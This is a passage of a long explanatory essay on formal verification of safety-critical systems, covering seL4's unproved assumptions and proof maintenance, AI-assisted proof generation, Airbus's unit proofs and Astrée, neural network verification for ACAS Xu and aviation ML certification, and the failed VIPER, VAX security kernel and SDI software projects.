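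The verified kernel also runs on a single processor core, and while running it responds to interrupts only at a few chosen points in long operations. If two cores could run kernel code at once, the proof would have to cover every way their steps could interleave.

seL4 is minimal, which makes it hard to use. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes", because developers must find or write their own file system, network software and drivers. Most successful products have come from teams that worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of the creators' university. Newer systems built on seL4, such as LionsOS, supply many of the missing parts.

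### What is still assumed or unproved

Late in 2026, the main gaps are these.

- *Hardware.* The proof assumes a processor that behaves as its formal description predicts. Radiation or deliberate physical interference can make that false. Some devices can also write directly to memory without going through the processor. seL4's developers therefore require formally verified drivers for such devices if the proof is to apply.
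- *Low-level code.* Besides the assembly and start-up code, the proof takes for granted that the kernel manages the processor's caches (small, fast memories) correctly.
- *Timing channels.* One program's use of memory changes what the caches contain, which affects how fast the next program runs. The second program can time itself and so learn something about the first. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, describes a defence called time protection. The kernel divides the larger caches between programs, clears the smaller ones whenever it switches program, and makes every switch take the same time. Researchers have not finished verifying it.
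- *Deadlines.* A correct kernel may still respond too late. An analysis from 2011 gave upper limits on seL4's response times, but the tool and the hardware timings behind it became unusable. Sillitoe (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, describes the work to rebuild it for 64-bit RISC-V processors.
- *Several cores.* The proofs cover one core. Proofcraft is extending them to a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core.
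- *The real-time version.* This version puts a strict limit on each task's processor time, so that a minor task cannot delay a critical one. Proofcraft proved it correct on RISC-V in June 2026 and is now working on 64-bit Arm.

A flaw in one of these unproved parts came to light in July 2026. On some 32-bit Arm processors, a program with the right capabilities could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer in use, because the kernel did not check for this. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) rates the flaw as critical and lists every earlier version as affected, including verified configurations. The proof that no program could crash the kernel assumed that cache maintenance worked correctly. Systems built with seL4's standard toolkits did not give their components the capabilities needed for the attack.

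For the next release, 17.0.0, the developers audited code the proofs don't cover, and Anthropic reported several of the problems they fixed. Klein and colleagues had written in 2010 that anyone wanting to attack the kernel's proved properties would have to look at the proofs' assumptions.

### Keeping the proof up to date

A proof applies only to the version of the code that engineers verified, so changing the kernel can require more proof work. The effort depends less on the number of new lines than on how many invariants they disturb. In the original project, small optimisations took little effort to re-verify. One new system call, which combined several existing ones, took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. Interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. The team later added a feature to speed up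 calls between programs. It made up less than 5% of the code, but it violated key invariants about capabilities and took about a person-year to verify, or 17% of the original proof effort.

Sometimes the proof restricts what users can do until someone extends it. The confidentiality proof used to require a timetable, built into the kernel, that gave each group of programs the same time slots for as long as the system ran. In 2026 Proofcraft designed and verified a more flexible scheduler, so a system can now use one timetable while starting up and another afterwards.

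Moving seL4 to a new circuit board used to require a proof expert even for simple changes, such as devices at different memory addresses. As a result, the proofs held for only three of the 22 Arm platforms that seL4 supported. Proofcraft rewrote the proofs to hold for a range of addresses and settings instead of particular values. In the year before the 2025 seL4 summit, the verified share of Arm platforms rose from 13% to 90%, and developers added one new platform without any proof work.

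AI could reduce the remaining labour. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, trained small language models on existing seL4 proofs to suggest one proof step at a time. Isabelle tries each suggestion. Other tools repair failed steps, discard lines of argument that lead to a counterexample, and try to finish proofs when the search stalls. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4, while Sledgehammer, Isabelle's main automatic prover, proved 40.3% on its own.

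But many of those theorems have very short proofs. The ones the system proved account for only 36.2% of the lines of human-written proof, and it proved about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. He and colleagues also estimate that the system saves experts 79.8% of their proof-writing effort, but this figure counts a one-line proof the same as a long one. The benchmark also supplied the statement of every theorem, so it did not test whether AI can work out which invariants a kernel needs.

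These results probably understate what AI can now do, because the models had at most 7 billion parameters and the best current ones are far more capable. In November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues) reported that AI agents had written about 6.5 million lines of checked proof for the code of the messaging service Signal.

### The kernel and the seven conditions

seL4 has a *closed world* because it has *complete mediation*: programs can affect the kernel and each other only through calls that the proof covers. Timing channels and devices that write directly to memory are the known exceptions.

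The *specification* was easier to settle than in railway signalling. Signalling engineers have to formalise rules that already exist, whereas the seL4 team designed the kernel and its specification together. The team could change the design when something proved awkward to verify, and Klein and colleagues call this freedom essential to finishing on time. It also helped with *tractable state*, because the team could keep the kernel small and its handling of memory and interrupts simple, and with *defined semantics*, because the programmers agreed to avoid features of C that are hard to reason about.

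seL4 makes little use of a *safe fallback state*. Its specification defines a correct response to every call, even if that response is only an error message, so the kernel is never in doubt about what to do. A fallback may therefore matter less for a component that has a right answer to every input. The machine around the kernel may still need one, since an aircraft has to keep flying when its software receives an error.

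On *recoverable cost*, Heiser thinks only a highly reusable product could justify so much effort. seL4 now runs in national security systems, NIO electric cars and air-to-ground communication equipment. Public bodies, including DARPA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, still pay for much of the proof work.

Regulation has helped little so far. A draft European standard for operating systems, written to support the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, originally left out formal verification, so the maker of a verified kernel would have had to produce weaker evidence as well, for example by scanning the source code for memory errors. June Andronick, who heads both Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, proposed adding proofs of correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The drafters accepted all three proposals but had not finished the standard by the 2026 summit.

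## Aircraft software, hand-written and learned

Aviation already has a certification standard that accepts proofs as evidence, which is what seL4's developers are seeking in Europe. DO-178 sets objectives for developing and checking civil aircraft software. Airbus has used proofs about conventional code under both version B (1992) and version C (2011). Engineers now also want aircraft to use neural networks, which get their behaviour from training data instead of written instructions, and regulators have to decide how much of the old method still applies.

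How much rigour DO-178 requires depends on how much harm a failure could do. The Air Current, an aerospace news service, reports that level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic and level E where it would not affect safety. Engineers turn the needs of the system into high-level requirements, break these down into low-level requirements for individual functions, and then write and compile the code. They check the result of each step against the one before. By 2018 this checking made up about 70% of the cost of developing avionics software, according to *Formalise to automate*, a paper on Airbus's methods by Brahmi, Delmas and other Airbus engineers and contractors.

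### Proving one function at a time

Since 2002 Airbus has replaced some of its unit tests with unit proofs, which Souyris, Wiels and colleagues describe in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*. An engineer writes the low-level requirements of a function in logic, and a programmer writes the function in C. The engineer then uses a tool called Caveat to help prove that the code meets the requirements.

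Caveat works backwards from the end of the function. If x must be at most 100 after the statement "x = x + 1", then x must be at most 99 before it. Repeating this for every statement gives a condition on the function's inputs. The code is correct if that condition follows from what the requirements assume about the inputs. Caveat calculates the condition automatically, but an engineer often has to help prove it.

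Brahmi and colleagues give a small example from a real driver. The function reports whether a data transfer has finished. The hardware keeps a status register with one bit for "busy" and one for "error", and the function has four requirements:

- It reads the register exactly once.
- If the busy bit is set, it returns "busy".
- If the busy bit is clear and the error bit is set, it returns "transfer error".
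- If both bits are clear, it returns "OK".

The single read matters because the hardware can change the register at any moment, so two reads might disagree. The proof tool also checks that the cases cover every possible input. They do here, because two bits have four combinations and "busy" takes two of them. The tool proved this function correct without help.

Airbus has used unit proof for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013), by Moy, Ledinot and co-authors at Airbus and elsewhere, reports that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs after a change. The paper gives no figures for the difference.

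Unit proof can miss errors in how functions interact. Each function may meet its own requirements even if one calls another based on a wrong assumption about what the other does. Airbus also left its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so it still had to test the assembled program against them.

### Astrée and the code it suits

Some operations are errors whatever the requirements are, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. Astrée, a tool based on abstract interpretation, can prove that a complete C program contains none of these run-time errors. Such a tool is practical only if it raises few false alarms. At one per thousand lines, engineers would have to investigate 500 false alarms in a program of 500,000 lines.

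Astrée's developers solved this by specialising it for control programs that repeatedly read inputs and compute outputs, and that a code generator produces from engineers' diagrams. Souyris and colleagues report almost no false alarms on these programs, even at 500,000 lines, but do not promise the same precision on other programs. Dassault had a similar experience with its Falcon business jets, whose flight control code also comes from diagrams. In trials on units of about 50,000 lines, abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the properties, and theorem provers dealt with the rest.

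Aircraft software also has to produce its answers on time. In the most critical programs, engineers fix the order of tasks at design time. A tool called aiT calculates an upper limit on each task's running time from the machine code and a model of the processor. If three tasks share a 10-millisecond slot and their limits are 2, 3 and 4 milliseconds, they will always finish in time. Each task also gets a fixed amount of stack memory in advance, and another tool calculates the most it could need. Like seL4's lack of a heap, these restrictions remove possibilities that the proof would otherwise have to cover.

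Some of the tools also check assumptions that others rely on. Airbus's newer unit proofs treat numbers in the program as exact real numbers and assume that arithmetic never overflows. Because real processors round, a tool called Fluctuat proves that the rounding errors are small enough to ignore, and Astrée proves that no overflow occurs.

### When a proof may replace a test

Under DO-178B, unit proof counted as a departure from the standard, and Airbus had to persuade the authorities to accept it. DO-178C came with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which lets proof serve as the main evidence for many objectives.

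Replacing tests raised a technical problem. Engineers who test a program also measure which parts of the code the tests have run. Code that never runs may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or a piece of program that nobody asked for. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 requires four other checks:

1. Engineers prove every requirement and justify every assumption behind the proofs.
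2. They show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output.
3. They show that no output depends on data it should not depend on.
4. They look for code that corresponds to no requirement, by review or by some analysis other than a formal one.

Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that no formal method can find every missing requirement. The second check would reveal that nobody had specified what the driver does when both bits are clear, but not that returning "OK" was wrong.

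Aviation's safety record provides little evidence about the value of proof. Moy and Ledinot report that nobody had died because of faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. But most aircraft software in that period was checked by tests and reviews, not proof. Their statement also excludes deaths caused by wrong requirements, so the 1993 Warsaw accident does not contradict it. Airbus used proof mainly to reach the level of assurance that testing already gave, at lower cost.

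Even so, Airbus applied it only in part. Brahmi and colleagues wrote in 2018 that completely formal development was "still not quite tractable" for most avionics software. They instead wrote low-level requirements in a formal language and had a compiler turn them into either proof conditions or test checks, so engineers could choose a method for each function. About 90% of the code suited proof, and about 90% of the proofs were automatic once engineers had supplied loop invariants. Airbus wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. Its engineers expected a 50% cut on the first two projects but had no firm measurements. They were also replacing Caveat, which was obsolete, and adopting CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof. AI agents have since become able to write proofs and may reduce the remaining manual work.

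### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft computer. Researchers then trained 45 neural networks to approximate the table in a few megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height (nine values).

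Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the two speeds. It has five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Because every input is a physical quantity, people can write useful properties as inequalities. One of them concerns another aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching:

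- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- the direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- the aircraft are flying almost directly towards each other, at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second.

Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

The networks consist mainly of ReLU units. A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive, and it passes that input through. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, the network is a set of linear equations, and a standard procedure can check the property. Solvers therefore split the problem into cases according to which units are on.

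Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two units h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and the output y = h₁ + h₂. We want to prove that y is never more than 1. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges shows only that y is at most 2. We can prove the tighter bound by splitting on the sign of x. If x is positive or zero, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

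Each of the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network can be on or off, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that avoids listing them all. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. Reluplex lets units temporarily violate the ReLU rule, repairs the violations, and splits into cases only on units that keep needing repair. It proved the head-on property for all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tried. It found inputs that violated another property, and it ran out of time on a few problems.

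A counterexample from a neural network is harder to act on than one from a program. A programmer can look for the faulty line, but no single weight in the network corresponds to the mistake, so engineers have to retrain it and verify it again.

### From the network to the flight

Proving that a network satisfies the head-on property does not prove that the aircraft will fly safely. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 1,940 feet per second cover 1,800 feet in 0.93 seconds. A network that orders a hard left turn at that distance satisfies the property, but if the aircraft are at the same height, the turn probably comes too late.

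Each ACAS Xu property covers a single decision. Whether two aircraft miss each other depends on a series of decisions, switching between the 45 networks, how quickly the drone turns, how accurate its sensors are, and what the other aircraft does. In Jackson's terms, the solver proves part of the specification S, but the proof does not supply the environment assumptions E needed to establish the requirement R, that the aircraft stay apart.

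Researchers can close some of this gap by verifying a network together with a model of the machine it controls. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes several problem sets of this kind. In one, the solver has to show that a system starting anywhere in a safe region will still be in that region after the next step. This is an inductive invariant, like the one for the railway junction, but the systems have only two to six state variables. Another set uses a second small neural network to model the physics of a drone that moves in two dimensions. A proof about the modeled drone applies to a real one only if the second network is accurate.

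### How large a network can be

Some of the original ACAS Xu proofs took days, while the 2026 competition gave solvers 116 seconds for each. The best solvers first use graphics processors to calculate bounds on every unit, then split into cases only where the bounds are too loose, as in the small example above. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. This rate is not the chance of success on a new network, because the contestants voted on which problem sets counted in the main track.

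The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, over 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because some of the problems for that network let only one pixel change, which leaves most units fixed.

Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The two image transformers in the competition have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, while language models have billions. Their designers had to make them shallow and narrow so that solvers might be able to verify them. The two networks classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

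The solvers themselves belong to the trusted base, and eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A bug in the newest solver accounted for most of these faulty answers, but two established solvers gave 94 and 58. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and had none on record. Some of its errors may have gone unnoticed, though, because the organisers usually learn that a claimed proof is wrong only when another solver finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want solvers eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel does.

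Rounding is a further weakness, because many solvers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the hardware it runs on rounds. When the network only narrowly satisfies or violates a property, the solver's result can therefore be wrong for the network as it runs.

### No formula for "pedestrian"

A neural network that processes camera images takes pixel brightness values as its inputs, and none of these represents distance or speed. Networks are trained to recognize pedestrians largely because nobody can write an inequality over pixels that is true exactly when the picture shows a pedestrian.

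Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take an image x₀ that a person has labelled and a small number ε, and ask the solver to show that

if every value in x differs from the corresponding value in x₀ by at most ε, the network gives x the same label as x₀.

Images in one common test set are 32 pixels square and in colour, so each has 3,072 values. A typical ε is 1/255, or one step of brightness, so each value can go down a step, stay the same or go up a step. The theorem therefore covers up to 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 1,400 digits, but a person could hardly tell any of them from the original. It does not cover the same pedestrian in a different coat or one metre to the left.

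Even this limited property is hard to achieve. Ladner and colleagues list networks that a researcher trained specifically to make proofs easier. On the same kind of images, one network labels 83.5% correctly, but only 66.0% are both correctly labelled and proved robust to changes of two brightness steps. For a network trained to withstand eight steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

Some researchers study input changes that are more meaningful than a shift in brightness. One problem set covers camera movements, but these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Its designers put an image-generating network in front of it, so that the inputs to the combined network are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. People can state properties in terms of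 these inputs. But the proof then covers only the images that the generator produces, and only testing can show how well those match real camera images.

Language raises the same difficulty. In another set, a language model turns sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies them, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. To specify "sentences with the same meaning", researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and took the smallest box containing the resulting points. The proof shows that the small network classifies every point in the box the same way. It doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or rewordings that fall outside the box.

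### A standard for frozen models

The missing specification is a problem for certification as well as proof. Under DO-178, every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a network's intended behaviour emerges from training, and that nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help either. Every input exercises all the units to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

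The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a standard to fill the gap. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It treats the trained model and the processing of its data as one component, and sets objectives for the data, the training, the finished model and its installation on the aircraft. Most of the assurance comes from controlling this process and measuring performance. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft, describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Meeting such thresholds does not prove that a property holds for all inputs.

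The first version of the standard covers only models that engineers train on labelled examples and then freeze, so that they stop learning before flight. The model that flies is therefore the one that was tested on the ground, and on suitable hardware it always gives the same output for the same input. Freezing does not make the model correct or supply a specification. The standard also goes only up to level C, so engineers cannot use it where a failure could be catastrophic.

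The standard has not yet appeared. In August 2025 the working group was addressing about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, is due in June 2027.

Regulators are moving at a similar pace. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet responded to comments on these rules, and that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA has also extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning and to more autonomous systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications. It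 agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins chose this function because little depends on it, as the pilot can ignore the advice.

### What changes when the code is learned

Five of the seven conditions separate the hand-written program from the two kinds of network.

| Condition | Airbus control program | ACAS Xu network | Camera network |
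|---|---|---|---|
| Closed world | Engineers list the inputs and their ranges | Holds for one decision, but not for a whole flight | Fails, because anything may come into view |
| Stable specification | Written requirements for each function | Inequalities for some situations | None for the objects it should recognise |
| Tractable state | Achieved by restricting code, timing and memory | Achieved with case splitting | Only for small changes to given images |
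| Defined semantics | Yes | Yes, once frozen, apart from rounding | Yes, once frozen, apart from rounding |
| Complete mediation | Holds for commands, but not for wind | Only if the drone has to obey the advice | Fails, because other components act on its output |

A neural network with frozen weights still has defined semantics. It computes simple arithmetic, and in that respect it is easier to reason about than C. But replacing hand-written code with a learned network loses the specification, and a faster solver cannot restore it.

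Airbus had the advantage on *recoverable cost* because its proofs, unlike SafeCap's, replaced checks it would otherwise have paid for. Network proofs need little labour because the solvers are automatic, but these proofs do not yet replace much other checking. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis of networks among the methods that EASA is still exploring as possible evidence.

An aircraft in flight has no *safe fallback state* as simple as stopping a train, so if one controller fails, another has to take over. This is one reason level C matters. Regulators are in effect accepting networks only where a pilot or a conventional system can prevent the worst outcome. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses run-time assurance, which automates this arrangement. A monitor checks the learned component and switches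 control to a simpler, trusted controller if the aircraft approaches a limit. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the network, but they must show that the monitor always acts early enough for the backup controller to recover the aircraft.

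## Three projects of the 1980s that failed

Engineers finished the railway systems, seL4 and the Airbus programs and put them into service, but three projects of the 1980s were less successful. The VIPER microprocessor went on sale with an incomplete proof, Digital Equipment Corporation cancelled its VAX security kernel before selling it, and the battle-management software for the US Strategic Defense Initiative never had a settled specification.

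### VIPER and its four levels

The British Ministry of Defence started the VIPER project because it feared that faulty computers would kill people. Scientists at its Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE) designed a 32-bit microprocessor for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. They kept the design simple to make a proof feasible. VIPER has few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and it halts on an illegal instruction or an unexpected arithmetic overflow. A later version runs in pairs, and both chips halt if their results differ.

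RSRE described the chip at four levels.

1. The *top-level specification* gives the effect of one instruction on the memory and on the registers that a programmer can see.
2. The *major-state machine* splits each instruction into phases, such as fetching it and reading from memory.
3. The *block model* shows the main components, such as the arithmetic unit, and the connections between them.
4. The *gate-level design* lists the logic gates that the manufacturer builds.

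RSRE planned to link these levels by proof, to show that the gates did what the top-level specification required, but only one link was ever complete.

| Levels | What people did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Top level and major-state machine | A machine-checked proof | Any check of the arithmetic |
| Top level and block model | A formal analysis of what the block model does for each type of instruction | A proof that the results match the top level |
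| Block model and gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns | A proof that the patterns cover every case |

John Cullyer of RSRE first proved the link between the top level and the major-state machine by hand, in three weeks. RSRE then hired Avra Cohn of Cambridge University to repeat the work in the HOL proof assistant. This took her six months and over a million inferences, and she found that Cullyer had proved something false. The major-state machine checked whether the previous instruction was illegal, instead of the one it had just fetched. The chips did not have this fault, because RSRE had written the major-state machine only to help with the proof.

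Even the corrected proof established little. Cohn explains in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that both levels represent the arithmetic unit by the same expression, which the proof never evaluates. The proof would therefore succeed whatever the unit computed.

The block model does specify the arithmetic, but RSRE had supplied part of the model as a drawing. Cohn had to translate the drawing into logic, and guessed some of the connections from the names of the lines. In her first attempt she swapped two names and derived plausible results from the faulty description before she happened to notice the mistake. After about seven million inferences, she had worked out what the block model does for every type of instruction, provided that nobody resets the chip and the memory responds in time. She still had to prove that these results agreed with the top level.

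Addition is one of the easier cases. The top-level specification extends each 32-bit number to 33 bits by repeating its leading bit, adds the two numbers, and keeps the last 32 bits of the sum. The block model adds the original numbers and keeps the last 32 bits. Repeating the leading bit adds either 0 or 2³² to a number's value, and neither can change the last 32 bits of the sum, so the two levels agree. But HOL had no library of theorems about strings of bits, so Cohn would have had to build one. For other instructions, the agreement was much less obvious. In 1988 she decided that finishing would take much more work and be of little research interest.

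For the gates, RSRE used a kind of simulation it called intelligent exhaustion. An AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever the other input is, so three simulations can cover all four combinations of inputs. The method exposed errors in early designs that RSRE thought ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. However, nobody proved that the 6,000 patterns covered every case. The arithmetic unit was also too large for the method, so RSRE simulated its eight 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole unit.

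Brock and Hunt reviewed this work for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991) and concluded that nobody had formally verified VIPER. They also found gaps in the top-level specification, which omits resets and the halt that follows when memory fails to respond. The proofs therefore could not cover some of the chip's most important safety features. The specification also treats numbers only as patterns of bits and never defines which integers they represent, so a programmer could not have used it to prove that a program adds two signed integers correctly.

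Brock and Hunt worked for Computational Logic, which had developed its own verified processor and so had some interest in finding fault with VIPER. But Cullyer, who had led the formal work at RSRE, accepted their criticisms and repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of a draft.

### What the buyers heard

MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) describes how the claims made for VIPER grew as it moved towards the market. In its own account at the end of 1986, RSRE said that formal methods had been used to prove the gate-level designs correct, but made clear that part of the proof was unfinished. Promotional material left out that qualification and promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification. *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip".

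Cohn objected that a proof can apply only to a description of a chip, not to the chip itself, and that as far as she knew nobody had formally proved anything at or near gate level. She wanted anyone who called a system verified to state which levels the proof connected and what it assumed. She also doubted that her proofs had much bearing on the chips on sale, which manufacturers were already making when she began, apparently from different design documents.

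Charter Technologies, a small company near RSRE, bought a licence to sell VIPER technology in January 1988. Cohn's critical report reached RSRE that May, but Charter said it did not see her findings until mid-1989. According to the *Computer Weekly* article in Windley's *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (1990), an Australian company using VIPER to control railway crossings then threatened legal action against both Charter and the ministry. In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry for its losses. It went bankrupt before the case was heard, so no court ruled on what counts as a proof.

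In 1988 a defence minister expected VIPER to be in critical military equipment from the early 1990s, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament. Three years later another minister said that the ministry did not use it in any safety-critical system. He also called VIPER the best processor available for such systems and said that nobody had found an error in its design (Hansard, 1991).

That may well have been true, and VIPER also sold poorly for reasons besides the dispute over its proof. MacKenzie notes that the chip was too slow and simple for many uses, that customers preferred processors whose faults they already knew, and that government policy prevented the ministry from requiring its own suppliers to use VIPER. Unlike Line 14, VIPER had no customer that insisted on formal methods.

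VIPER therefore lacked *recoverable cost*. It also lacked *defined semantics* at its lower levels, because one description was partly a drawing, and RSRE checked the gates in a simulation language that had no formal connection to the logic. Better provers, with a formal language for every level, could have completed the proof. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge and the company lowRISC have since verified CHERIoT-Ibex, another 32-bit processor. Business Weekly's *lowRISC C.I.C. powers-up influential technology toolbox* describes their proof as a check that, for any stream of instructions, the processor performs the same memory operations as its formal specification. The University of Oxford reports that the early work was a third-year undergraduate project. A finished proof would have made VIPER's advertising more accurate, but would not have made the chip faster or given customers a reason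 to switch.

### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) designed its security kernel for customers who kept information of different sensitivity on one VAX computer. The kernel was a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several separate ones. Each virtual machine could run one of DEC's existing operating systems, VMS or ULTRIX, with its usual applications, while the kernel controlled what information could pass between the virtual machines. Paul Karger and colleagues, who built the kernel, report in *A Retrospective on the VAX VMM Security Kernel* (1991) that it ran well enough for them to do much of their development work on a system running it.

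DEC was aiming for A1, the highest rating in the US Defense Department's security criteria, known as the Orange Book. To earn it, a developer had to write a formal model of the security policy and a formal top-level specification, and show that the specification satisfied the policy. A typical policy forbids a program that has read secret data from writing to an unclassified file. The developer also had to show that the code matched the specification, but an informal demonstration backed by tests was enough.

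A1 also required developers to look for covert channels, which let programs communicate through mechanisms not intended for communication. Suppose two virtual machines share a disk. A program in one can send a 1 by keeping the disk busy and a 0 by leaving it idle, and a program in the other can read the message by timing its own disk requests. DEC's engineers responded with "fuzzy time", which made the clocks that programs could read slightly random, so small timing differences were harder to measure. seL4's developers hope to close the same kind of leak with time protection.

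DEC cancelled the kernel before it went on sale. The decision was commercial rather than a response to a failed proof or a security breach, so the missing condition was probably *recoverable cost*. The A1 rules help explain why the cost was hard to recover. If customers wanted the kernel to support a new kind of device, engineers might have to revise the formal specification, repeat the search for covert channels, and show again that the code matched the specification, in addition to writing and testing a driver. A competitor without an A1 rating could skip the extra work, and few customers outside government needed the rating.

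Better provers alone would probably not have saved the product. They would have reduced the work in some of these steps, but much of the work was not proof, and they could not have created more customers. The design has lasted better than the product. Two decades later, *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) drew on it for lessons about access control, layering, minimisation and assurance. seL4, a later success in the same field, avoids the problem of new devices by keeping drivers out of the kernel.

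### Software for a war in space

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press nicknamed Star Wars, was to use sensors and weapons, many of them in space, to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Battle-management software would track the missiles, decide which weapon should fire at which target, and coordinate the system.

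The computer scientist David Parnas joined a panel that advised on this software, and resigned in 1985. He had helped develop software for the Navy's A-7 aircraft and was still a Navy consultant. He told The New York Times (1985) that he did not object to weapons development in general. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) based his argument on the nature of the task.

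1. *Unknown targets.* The software must aim at missiles and ignore decoys, but nobody can be certain what either will look like until the attack begins.
2. *An adversary who adapts.* The attacker will try to jam communications and destroy sensors and weapons, so designers cannot predict which parts of the system will still be working.
3. *No realistic test.* Nobody can rehearse a full nuclear attack. The real one would be over too quickly for engineers to find and correct a mistake.
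4. *No settled specification.* Since the targets and the state of the system are unknown, and the sensors and weapons will keep changing, engineers cannot write down exactly what the software should do.

Parnas concluded that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software, even if it happened to work. He did not think program verification would solve this problem, because he could not see what a proof would mean without a specification.

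In Jackson's terms, a proof needs assumptions E about the environment, and here an opponent would have chosen much of that environment and kept it secret. A proof is still possible against an opponent, as with seL4, but seL4 relies on memory hardware to limit what hostile programs can do. Nothing comparable limited the shape, number or behaviour of Soviet decoys.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. This is a fair answer to the claim that large programs cannot be verified even in principle, and later progress in theorem proving supports it. But it does not refute the first and fourth premises, which concern what there is to prove rather than how hard the proof would be.

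The main official reply was the Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986), written by a panel of experts from industry, government and universities. It concluded that suitable computers and battle-management software could be built with technology that could be developed in the following years. The panel wanted a loosely coordinated system, with most decisions made separately within each group of weapons. The failure of one group would then do less harm to the others, and engineers could test a few groups to estimate how a large number would behave together.

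This design answers part of the second premise well, because the system no longer depends on every component surviving. It also makes testing easier. However, every group would still have to distinguish missiles from decoys that nobody had seen. If all the groups ran the same software, one unexpected decoy could fool all of them, and a test against the wrong decoys would not reveal this weakness.

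The two sides also disagreed about what the system was for. In *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz defended the Eastport report by saying that critics had responded to their own concerns, and that the panel's job had been to discuss technology and management, not to propose national policy. But the system's specification depends on the policy. A defence that stops half the missiles might still deter an attack, because the attacker could not know which missiles would get through, but it would not make nuclear weapons obsolete. Even a defence that stopped 99% of 1,000 warheads would let ten through. Parnas judged the software against Reagan's goal, and someone with a more modest goal could accept most of his premises and still want to build the system.

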